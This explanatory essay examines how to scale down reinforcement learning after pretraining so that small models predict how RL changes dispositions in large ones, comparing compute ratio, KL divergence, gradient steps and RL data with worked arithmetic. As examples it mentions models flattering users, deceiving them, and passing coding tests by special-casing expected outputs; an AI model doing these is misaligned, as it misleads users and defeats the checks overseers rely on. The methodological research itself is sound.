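# Which quantity to hold fixed when scaling down reinforcement learning after pretraining

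## What a small-scale reinforcement learning experiment has to preserve

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. In post-training, they train the model further to behave in a particular way. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences.

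Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. RL can instil habits that nobody asked for. For example, some chat models tend to agree with whatever the user says, which Lambert connects to preference data that favour sounding supportive over being accurate. This tendency is a disposition, meaning something a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Tendencies to deceive the user or exploit a faulty test are also dispositions.

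Researchers who want to know how RL changes dispositions often study small models, because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. They then have to decide how much RL to give the small model so that they can learn something about a large one from the result. They could hold fixed the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, the statistical distance the model moves from its starting point, the number of weight updates, or the amount of RL data. For the same large run, these four rules can give amounts of RL that differ by factors of thousands.

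### One step of RL

RL starts from an existing model, called the base model and written π0. The letter π stands for the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Developers often apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained model before RL, training it on fixed example answers without sampling from the model itself. In that case, the base model for RL is the model after SFT.

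According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the most common algorithm in published work on large-scale RL for reasoning. In each step, the current model writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch, and a checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". It then adjusts the weights slightly to make answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

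If four of sixteen answers to a maths problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt have no effect on the weights.

Each complete attempt is an episode, or rollout, and the tokens the model generates in its episodes are the RL tokens. Each update of the weights is a gradient step. The method is on-policy because the model being trained generates the answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using batches of 48 prompts with 16 answers each. That is 768 episodes per batch and about 5.7 million in total.

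On-policy RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the samples, so the base rate, the probability that the base model shows a given behaviour before RL, limits which dispositions can develop early on. If the base model exploits a faulty test once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 768 episodes has about a 7% chance of containing at least one example.

### Why miniatures, and what an invariant would do

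Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, worked at small scale for two reasons. Systematically varying both pretraining and RL is too expensive at frontier scale, and ordinary pretraining corpora are so large and mixed that nobody can tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining or from RL. They therefore used chess instead of language, built models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

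The same reasons apply to alignment training, in which developers try to give a model the dispositions they want. Researchers are still far from explaining why it works as well as it does. To find out, a researcher would remove one suspected ingredient, retrain the model, check whether the good behaviour survives, and repeat this for each ingredient and with several random seeds. Training a model this many times is feasible at small scale.

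Small-scale experiments can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that RL methods that look better at small compute budgets can turn out worse at large ones. They measured the share of maths problems solved, and there is no obvious reason to expect dispositions to scale more predictably.

Engineers who test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel have a related problem, which they partly solve by trying to match the Reynolds number, a quantity that combines speed, size and the properties of the air. At speeds well below that of sound, two flows around the same shape follow the same pattern if their Reynolds numbers are equal. The Reynolds number is an invariant, meaning a quantity that, when equal in a small and a large experiment, makes the outcome of interest equal too.

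For RL, let q be a measure of how much RL a model has had, and let Δ(N, q) be the resulting change in a disposition for a model with N parameters. Then q is an invariant for that disposition if Δ(small, q) = Δ(large, q) when both models train on the same kind of task with the same reward. The equality has to hold over a range of q, since two different curves can cross at one point. The researcher must also be able to set or measure q without knowing how the large model's disposition changed, or else the change itself would trivially qualify.

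Exact equality is a demanding requirement. A quantity q that fails it would still be useful if it preserved the ranking of training methods, so that when method A produces more deception than method B in the miniature at matched q, it also does so in the large model.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

An invariant is always an invariant for some outcome, and most of the measurements in this field do not concern dispositions at all.

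Task performance is how well the model does what RL trained it to do. The chess study by Shen and colleagues measures it as the share of puzzles solved.

Forgetting is the loss of skills the model had before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured it separately from performance on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or tool use, tested it on held-out problems from that task, and recorded the drop on six benchmarks of existing skills, including general knowledge and coding. One of the six, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which is close to a disposition, but they treated it as another skill to retain.

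Their work also illustrates what evidence for an invariant looks like. In a toy image-recognition task, the researchers plotted forgetting against the distance between the trained and base models, and the results for SFT and RL fell on a single curve. The curve held across training methods in one very small network, but this doesn't show that it holds across model sizes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser relation in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets.

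The third outcome, disposition, is the one at issue here, and it can diverge from the other two. For example, a model that learns to pass coding tests by special-casing the expected outputs scores higher on its task and may forget nothing, but its disposition has changed for the worse.

The usual way to measure a disposition is to put the model in many situations where the behaviour could occur and count how often it does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used this method to measure emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The study gave a model fine-tuned on medical material 168 prompts from outside that subject, drew eight answers to each, and classed 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) as misaligned. The rates for the equivalent models fine-tuned on finance and sport were 34.5% and 27.3%.

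If all 1,344 answers were independent, the standard error on 26.8% would be about 1.2 percentage points. But the eight answers to each prompt tend to resemble each other, and if they were always alike, the standard error would be 3.4 points. The gap between the medical and sports models is therefore noise, and a claim that a small and a large model changed "equally" can be no more precise than these errors allow.

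The choice of measure matters too. The same study took fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how much fine-tuning shifted the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. On its ten validation pairs, the average shifts were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. By this measure the finance model is no worse than the others, though it gave misaligned answers noticeably more often when generating text freely. Ten pairs drawn from the medical model's answers are weak evidence, but the results suggest that two models can match on one measure of a disposition and differ on another.

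Even when the rate of a behaviour is the agreed measure, "equal change" has to be defined on some scale. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 31% are equal in percentage points, but the first is about fifteen times larger in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. Small and large models will often start from different base rates, so the choice of scale affects whether their changes count as equal. A small model may also be too weak to find the flaw in a faulty test, in which case its rate will be zero whatever its disposition to exploit the flaw.

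### The four candidates

The compute ratio is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) used for RL divided by the number used for pretraining. Holding it fixed means that if the large model's RL used 4% as many FLOPs as its pretraining, the small model's RL does too.

The KL budget is how far training may move a model from its base model, measured by KL divergence. Holding it fixed means training the small model until it has moved as far as the large one did. Some RL methods include a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but the strength of that penalty differs from the distance the model moves. Khatri and colleagues trained without this penalty, and their models still ended up at some KL divergence from their base models.

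The third candidate is the number of gradient steps. We have to count steps rather than batches of answers because, as Lambert notes, practitioners commonly take one to four steps on each batch before sampling new answers.

The fourth rule is to hold fixed the amount of RL data, measured in episodes or RL tokens. With one gradient step per batch, the number of RL tokens equals steps times episodes per batch times tokens per episode, so the third and fourth rules are equivalent if batch size and answer length stay the same. A researcher who shrinks the batch to fit a smaller machine, or whose small model writes shorter answers, has to choose between them.

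### Counting compute

A dense model uses all N of its parameters on every token. Its forward pass, which calculates predictions, takes about 2N FLOPs per token because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about twice that. Pretraining needs both passes, so it takes about 6N FLOPs per token.

In RL the model must first generate the token (2N) and then train on it (6N), which makes about 8N. Many set-ups also run a frozen copy of the base model, called the reference model, over the same text to check how far the policy has moved. That adds a forward pass and brings the total to 10N. Shen and colleagues use exactly these figures. The ratio for a model without a reference copy is then

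compute ratio = (8N × RL tokens) / (6N × pretraining tokens) ≈ 1.33 × RL tokens / pretraining tokens.

The parameter count cancels. To keep the compute ratio fixed is, under these rules, to let RL tokens grow in proportion to pretraining tokens.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a run that can be used to check the arithmetic. In this run, which used a reference model, a model of 3.09 billion parameters generated 14.3 million tokens over 19,200 episodes. Ten times 3.09 billion times 14.3 million gives 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, which matches the paper's figure. The paper adds that compute rises to 12N per token if the software recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens in a separate pass. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts such a pass and gets 10N without a reference model, while *sGPO* (2026) itemises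 10N but uses 12N to be safe. Two groups could therefore report RL compute that differs by half for the same number of tokens.

A larger error arises when the model generates many more tokens than it trains on. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates total FLOPs as 2N times the tokens processed in sampling plus 6N times the tokens used for training, which reduces to 8N per token only if the two counts match. *Divergent Paths* (2026) drops every group of episodes with identical rewards from training, and generation, including the repeated reading of context, takes 89% of all FLOPs. This implies roughly 24 tokens processed in generation for each one trained on, and about 2.2N total FLOPs per generated or reread token. The 8N rule would overstate total compute more than threefold.

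Compute can also be measured in GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Under the 8N rule, generation accounts for a quarter of RL's FLOPs, but Wolfe says it makes up most of what RL consumes in practice, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. A run's ratio of RL to pretraining compute will therefore usually be higher in GPU-hours than in FLOPs.

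### KL divergence, in both directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and the result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result.

Suppose a prompt allows two replies, one honest and one flattering. The base model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after RL the model gives each with probability 0.5. Reverse KL puts the trained model first:

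KL(π||π0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

Forward KL puts the base model first:

KL(π0||π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats.

Reverse KL is large when the trained model often does something the base model rarely did, while forward KL is large when the trained model has nearly abandoned something the base model used to do. If RL had removed the flattering reply altogether, reverse KL would be only 0.11 nats, but forward KL would be infinite. The penalty in RL training is normally reverse KL, as Lambert explains, and one can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the difference in log-probability between the two models. Shenfeld and colleagues related forgetting to forward KL, so a KL value from one literature cannot simply be used as the budget in the other. Both kinds of KL also depend on the prompts used to measure them, and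 Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task.

The last ambiguity is whether KL is measured per answer or per token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so KL per answer adds up the contributions of all the tokens, and KL per token divides that total by the number of tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, the KL per answer is 0.2 nats for a 200-token answer and 10 nats for a 10,000-token answer. Answers from small models and large reasoning models can easily differ this much in length, in which case matching KL per token leaves KL per answer different by a factor of fifty.

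Matching reverse KL per answer seems safer than matching it per token for a disposition that depends on a single decision. In the example above, moving from 10% to 50% flattery produces a reverse KL of 0.51 nats per answer, whatever the reply's length, provided nothing else about the replies changes. Per token, the same shift is 0.0026 nats in a 200-token reply and 0.00005 in a 10,000-token one.

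## One large training run scaled down by four rules

Suppose a developer pretrains a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then trains it with RL for 2,000 steps, each on 4,096 episodes of 8,000 tokens. The RL stage uses 8.2 million episodes and 66 billion tokens. At 6N FLOPs per pretraining token and 8N per RL token, pretraining takes 6 × 10^24 FLOPs and RL takes 5.2 × 10^22, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 0.87%.

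The number of episodes is realistic, since the 8-billion-parameter run by Khatri and colleagues had about 5.7 million. They also cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, both reasoning models, so 0.87% may be low for a recent model. That hardly affects the comparison, because under all four rules, ten times as many steps in the large run would mean ten times as much RL for the miniature.

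The miniature, also imaginary, has 100 million parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion tokens. At each step it trains on 64 episodes, each 500 tokens long. Both models take one gradient step per batch.

### What each rule gives the miniature

| Held fixed | RL tokens | Episodes | Gradient steps | RL compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Large run) | 66 billion | 8.2 million | 2,000 | 0.87% |
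| Compute ratio | 13 million | 26,000 | 410 | 0.87% |
| Gradient steps | 64 million | 128,000 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| RL data, in episodes | 4.1 billion | 8.2 million | 128,000 | 2.7 to 1 |
| RL data, in tokens | 66 billion | 131 million | 2 million | 44 to 1 |
| KL divergence | unknown before training | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Pretraining the miniature takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs. The ratio rule allows 0.87% of that for RL, enough for 13 million tokens, or about 410 steps of 64 episodes. With the large run's batch of 4,096 episodes, the same tokens would last only 6 steps.

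At the other end of the table, matching RL tokens gives the miniature 5,000 times as much RL as matching the ratio does. The miniature would then use 44 times as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The large model used less than 1% as much for RL as for pretraining, so it would be odd to call the miniature a small copy of it.

Compute alone doesn't determine which rule to choose. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps of 2,048 episodes each took about 160 GPU-hours for a 50-million-parameter model. The episode rule needs about twice as many episodes for a model twice the size, but the answers are short, so it would probably take hundreds of GPU-hours. A university group could afford this. The token rule would take about sixteen times more.

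The gaps between the rows come from three differences between the runs. The large model has 5,000 times as much pretraining data, and its run uses 64 times as many episodes per batch, each 16 times as long. Matching episodes divides the large run's 66 billion tokens by 16, matching steps divides them by 16 × 64 = 1,024, and matching the ratio divides them by 5,000.

A researcher can therefore satisfy both the ratio and step rules by shrinking the batch to 13 episodes, since 2,000 steps, each with 13 episodes of 500 tokens, come to 13 million tokens. But the researcher can't match both the ratio and the number of episodes in this example, because spreading 13 million tokens over 8.2 million episodes would leave 1.6 tokens for each.

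### Why the number of parameters cancels

The parameter count cancels out of the compute ratio because compute per token grows with model size by the same factor in both phases. The large model uses 8 × 10^11 FLOPs per RL token and 6 × 10^11 per pretraining token, and the miniature uses 8 × 10^8 and 6 × 10^8. For both models, the compute ratio is therefore 4/3 times the ratio of RL tokens to pretraining tokens.

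Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used the same cancellation to express RL compute in ordinary training tokens. With a reference model, one RL token takes as much compute as 5/3 training tokens. They count the prompt as well as the answer.

The ratio rule therefore sets the amount of RL data relative to the amount of pretraining data, whatever the size of the model. In the example, it gives 66 RL tokens for every 10,000 pretraining tokens. If the miniature had been pretrained on the same 10 trillion tokens as the large model, the ratio rule would give it 66 billion RL tokens, the same as the token rule. Anyone who defends the ratio rule has to explain why the effect of RL on a disposition should depend on how much text the model was pretrained on.

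The cancellation holds only if both runs do the same work per token. If only the large run has a reference model, its ratio rises to 1.09%, and a miniature without one would get 16 million RL tokens instead of 13 million. Discarding episodes has a larger effect. If the model trains on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, the factor 4/3 becomes (2 + 6f)/6. In *Divergent Paths*, f is about 1/24. At that fraction, the large run's ratio would be 0.25%, and a miniature that trained on everything it generated would get only 3.7 million RL tokens.

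Model size does matter when the FLOP budget is fixed. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compares models under equal post-training budgets, where a larger model gets fewer updates or rollouts. The miniature uses 10^16 FLOPs for its 13 million RL tokens. The same budget would cover about 13,000 tokens from the large model, less than two episodes. Wilhelm recommends that papers report both the total RL compute and how it was divided. This would help anyone building a miniature of a published run, because they can't work out the number of steps or episodes from a FLOP total alone.

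### Why the KL rule gives no number in advance

Given an estimate of answer length, a researcher can fill in every row of the table before training except KL divergence, which is an outcome of training. It depends on which answers earn rewards, how often the base model already gives them, and how large each weight update is. Shen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^-5 in their chess experiments, while Zhang and colleagues used 10^-6 for maths problems. The learning rate scales each update, so the same number of steps could move a model further in one set-up than in the other. Both groups gave their KL penalty a coefficient of 0.001, but that isn't enough to tell how far their models moved.

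To apply the KL rule, the researcher measures the large model's KL from its base model, then trains the miniature until its KL from its own base model reaches the same value. The numbers of steps, episodes and tokens are known only when training stops. The miniature may never reach that value, for instance if it fails every task and so receives no signal from the rewards.

A researcher who knows the large model's KL still has to decide whether to match it per answer or per token. If the large model's KL is 0.01 nats per token, it is 80 nats per 8,000-token answer. A miniature with the same KL per token has a KL of 5 nats per 500-token answer. To reach 80 nats per answer, it would need 0.16 nats per token, sixteen times the large model's value.

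The case for matching per answer when a disposition rests on a single decision assumed that nothing else about the answers changed, but such a decision can account for only a small part of the 80 nats. If the base model deceives the user once in 1,000 answers and RL makes it deceive every time, the change in that decision contributes only ln(1,000) = 6.9 nats. At least 73 nats must come from other changes, such as wording, layout or how the model reasons. Training the miniature to 80 nats per answer would pack a similar total of these other changes into much shorter answers, and the disposition might not change with them.

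The researcher could instead measure KL on the decision alone, by sorting answers into deceptive and honest ones and comparing the two models' rates of deception. That would remove the effect of length, but it would require knowing the large model's change in disposition, which the miniature is supposed to predict.

An average per token also has a weakness, because it doesn't show where the changes are. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level study of what RL changes, separates tokens by a KL threshold. It notes that when two models are close, as a base model and its RL-trained version often are, the KL on tokens below the threshold is typically far smaller than the threshold. An 8,000-token answer with a KL of 80 nats could consist of 7,900 tokens that barely changed and 100 that changed by 0.8 nats each, or it could have changed slightly everywhere. Both average 0.01 nats per token,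 though they may well reflect different changes in behaviour.

Answer length also affects KL penalties during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on whole answers adjusts each token according to the divergence at that token and all later ones, whereas a token-level penalty depends only on the divergence at that token. With a whole-answer penalty, the first token's adjustment sums 8,000 terms in the large model and 500 in the miniature, so the same coefficient can restrain the two models differently.

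### Changing one assumption at a time

The miniature's batch size, episode length and pretraining data were arbitrary. The next table shows the number of RL tokens that results from changing each one separately while keeping the large run the same.

| Miniature | Same ratio | Same steps | Same episodes | Same RL tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13 million | 64 million | 4.1 billion | 66 billion |
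| 512 episodes per step instead of 64 | 13 million | 512 million | 4.1 billion | 66 billion |
| 2,000 tokens per episode instead of 500 | 13 million | 256 million | 16 billion | 66 billion |
| 10 billion pretraining tokens instead of 2 billion | 66 million | 64 million | 4.1 billion | 66 billion |

Batch size changes the amount of RL data only under the step rule. Under the other three rules, a larger batch divides the same total into fewer steps, so the ratio rule's 410 steps become 51 when the batch size grows to 512.

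That division probably matters to the result. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) write the number of rollouts as problems per batch times rollouts per problem times update steps, and they varied each factor in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that parallel rollouts and sequential updates are not interchangeable, though they measured the share of problems solved, not any disposition. They had to adjust the learning rate when they changed the batch, and scaling it with the square root of batch size worked best. By that rule, the learning rate for a batch of 64 would be an eighth of that for a batch of 4,096, so two such runs would differ in learning rate even if they had the same number of steps.

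Longer episodes in the miniature increase its RL data under the step and episode rules, but not under the ratio and token rules. They also change the KL conversion. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer from the miniature is 20 nats from the base model instead of 5. If the large run's answers doubled to 16,000 tokens, the ratio and token rules would give the miniature twice as much RL data, while the step and episode rules would give it the same amount as before.

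Researchers often can't set episode length exactly, because it depends on when the model stops writing. In the worked FLOP counts of *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), answers average 3,000 tokens under one training method and 4,200 under another. Cheng and colleagues budget in rollouts because they could not reliably predict how many tokens a run would generate. The ratio and token rules therefore share some of the KL rule's difficulty, because a researcher can plan a token count but has to check it during training.

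Pretraining the miniature on more data changes its amount of RL only under the ratio rule. The original miniature was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the large model on 100. If the miniature also gets 100, the ratio rule gives it 66 million tokens and 2,048 steps of RL, almost exactly what the step rule gives. In this example, the whole fivefold gap between the two rules came from pretraining the miniature on relatively little text. The agreement depends on the batch size and episode length, so it is a coincidence and doesn't support either rule.

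### Where published miniatures fall

Zhang and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, matching the last row of the table in both. In most of their experiments, they followed this with 200 RL steps, each on 1,024 prompts with six answers per prompt. That makes 1.2 million episodes, which they estimate use as much compute as training on 4.2 billion tokens, or 42% of pretraining. Their estimate assumes that every episode fills the 2,048-token limit, so the true figure may be lower. They also split each batch into mini-batches of 256 prompts, which suggests four weight updates per step and about 800 in total.

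This miniature has up to 48 times the compute ratio of the imaginary large run, but fewer than half as many gradient steps and about a seventh as many episodes, so no single rule would produce it from that run.

Shen and colleagues trained their chess models for 1,000 to 5,000 RL steps, or 2 to 10 million episodes. Both ranges include the imaginary large run's figures. But in the best-performing runs of their 20-million-parameter model, RL used 5% to 32% of total compute, far more than the large run's 0.87%. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and then gave it 6,000 or 12,000 RL updates, close to the 7,400 steps that Khatri and colleagues gave a model 65 times larger.

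These groups weren't trying to copy a particular large run. They measured success on puzzles or maths, and Song and colleagues also measured forgetting, but none tested dispositions. Their settings show that a batch of 64 episodes is small by current standards. If the imaginary miniature used 2,048 episodes per step, as the chess experiments did, the step rule would give it 2 billion RL tokens, as many as in pretraining. Its compute ratio would be 1.4 to 1, about 156 times that of the large run.

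## The case for fixing the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute

The ratio rule makes sense if the habits a model learns in pretraining become harder to change as it trains on more text. Ten trillion tokens of pretraining text include flattery, honesty and cheating in a vast number of contexts. RL has to work against some of the resulting habits and can build on others. If the effect of RL depends on its size relative to pretraining, 13 million RL tokens could have the same effect on a model pretrained on 2 billion tokens as 66 billion have on a model pretrained on 10 trillion.

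A toy calculation makes the idea precise. Suppose that 10% of the replies in the pretraining text are flattering, and that all the replies RL reinforces are. Suppose too that the model ends up flattering people at the average rate across all its training data, except that each RL token counts as much as r pretraining tokens. With w RL tokens per pretraining token, the final rate of flattery is

(0.1 + rw) / (1 + rw).

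This formula doesn't include model size or the absolute amount of data, so two models with the same w and the same r end up equally flattering. In the worked example, w is 0.0066 for both the large run and the miniature with the same compute ratio. If r were 1, RL would raise the rate only from 10% to 10.6%. Reaching 50% takes an r of about 120.

The true r must be well above 1, since post-training turns a text predictor into a chat assistant using a tiny share of the tokens. The ratio rule works for any value of r, but it relies on the strong assumption that r is the same in the small model and the large one. A higher learning rate during RL, for example, would presumably raise r.

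The rule also has practical advantages, though they are not evidence that the ratio is an invariant. A researcher can calculate the ratio before training, but not the KL divergence, and developers who describe their RL budgets at all often compare them with pretraining. Of the three rules that determine the amount of RL in advance, this one gives the miniature the least in the worked example, so a small laboratory could repeat the experiment with many random seeds.

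### Training a model one way and then back

The best evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining persists comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a theorem and two kinds of experiment. The paper defines "elasticity" as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training.

For their theorem, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits by giving likely tokens short codes, so training a model to predict data amounts to training it to compress that data. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences and assume that a model can learn the tree only to a depth that increases with its size. They then ask how well one model compresses three datasets together: a large one that stands for pretraining,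 a smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning.

They find that as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. In the worked example, k is about 150 for the large run if we count RL tokens as the alignment data. For the miniature, k is the same if it matches the compute ratio, but 31 if it matches the number of steps.

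If the theorem applied to RL, the ratio would be a natural quantity to hold fixed when studying how easily later training undoes a disposition. The theorem is less relevant to how far RL moved the disposition in the first place.

The theorem has two problems. It weights each dataset by its size, which is the toy calculation with r equal to 1, but in practice alignment has a disproportionately large effect for its size. It also pools all the data into one mixture, so the order of training makes no difference, whereas alignment actually comes after pretraining.

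The other problem is an inconsistent sign. The paper defines a "normalized compression rate" as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it then treats a higher value as worse. By that definition, the theorem implies that alignment data become easier to compress as unrelated data are added, which is the opposite of forgetting them. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the experiments.

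One experiment tests whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, saving a copy of the model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 when the second copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when the first trained on the second's. Some gaps were negligible, such as 0.1719 backward against 0.1721 forward for the same model on TruthfulQA.

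The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss on a set of answers depends partly on how varied they are. If later copies write more varied answers, any model that trains on those answers will have a higher loss, whether or not it is pulled towards its pretrained state.

The other experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind of behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. In one version, the models continued film reviews, and a classifier was used to count the positive continuations. In the other, they answered questions that could elicit harmful replies, and a scoring model rated the safety of the answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first. But after a small amount of opposite training, their scores fell faster and ended up lower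 than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour.

They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found the initial fall was steeper in larger models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the effect too. They also tested copies of TinyLlama saved at points from 0.1 trillion to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the fall was steeper in the later copies.

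A positive tone and a willingness to give unsafe answers are close to dispositions, so these results are more relevant than most. However, the fine-tuning was SFT, except in a check on film reviews where the researchers did the reverse training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. None of the experiments used on-policy RL, which trains on text sampled from the model itself. That text is bound to resemble what the model already does, whereas the theorem assumes that the alignment data and the pretraining data are independent.

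The TinyLlama result fits the ratio rule because it suggests that more pretraining makes a model harder to change permanently. But the rule specifically requires that the RL needed grow in proportion to pretraining tokens. The TinyLlama copies differ thirtyfold in pretraining, which is enough to test proportionality, but the published curves show only the direction of the effect.

The Qwen result seems to conflict with the rule. Model size cancels out of the compute ratio, so under the rule size should make no difference once the ratio of data is fixed. Yet the larger models reverted faster after the same fine-tuning. The rule could still hold if the larger models had also been trained on proportionally more text, or if they reverted faster for another reason. For example, larger models may learn from fewer examples, including examples of bad behaviour. That could explain the trend with size,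 but it wouldn't alone explain why the models with more positive training ended up lower.

### RL after different amounts of pretraining

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues did use on-policy RL, and they varied both stages. They pretrained models of ten sizes on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and RL to train them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. They ran RL at four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from models with different amounts of pretraining.

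Their main outcome is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a puzzle. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, they summarise the results in one equation, which they call a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C / 10^20).

R is pass@1 after RL, L is the model's pretraining loss on games it hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the number of FLOPs spent on RL. The function f gives performance after 10^20 FLOPs of RL, and the slope g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The equation describes only the middle of the learning curve, since performance has to level off eventually.

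Pretraining loss predicts performance after RL very well. Their rank correlation was −0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of RL and −0.99 at 10^20. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL also depends on pretraining, and it correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. When the researchers refitted the equation with each model size left out in turn, ten times as much pretraining added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

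These refits also show how well small models predict larger ones. When all the 680-million-parameter runs were left out, the equation's typical error on them was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when one of the three smaller sizes was left out. The 680-million-parameter model was only 3.4 times larger than any model in the remaining data. Predicting a frontier model's results from a miniature requires extrapolating at least a thousand times further.

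The researchers also checked the pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and took 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion tokens onwards. Each checkpoint received the same SFT and then RL on a mixture of about 25,000 problems. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss performed better after RL, and the slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to chess. The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't test the effect of size.

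According to the equation, a tenfold increase in the compute ratio would improve some models more than others. It would raise pass@1 by about 3 percentage points more for a 680-million-parameter model pretrained on 10 billion tokens than for a 20-million-parameter model pretrained on 1 billion. If the ratio were an invariant for puzzle performance, every model would improve by the same amount.

The same argument counts against two of the other rules. If batch size and answer length stay fixed, a given model's RL compute grows in proportion to gradient steps, episodes and RL tokens, so a tenfold increase in any of them is a tenfold increase in compute, with the same unequal results. This conclusion depends on measuring gains in percentage points and on comparing models at similar stages of their learning curves. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to solving them all,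 and their slopes were low.

### The best share of RL rises with the budget

Shen and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. In the best-performing runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of total compute rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Extra pretraining initially helped more than extra RL, but its returns diminished.

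They then used their equation to estimate the best split for budgets and model sizes they hadn't tried. They considered 13 sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, with 260 budgets for each size and about 400 splits of each budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. Performance changes little near the optimum, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the upward trend held when they allowed for this.

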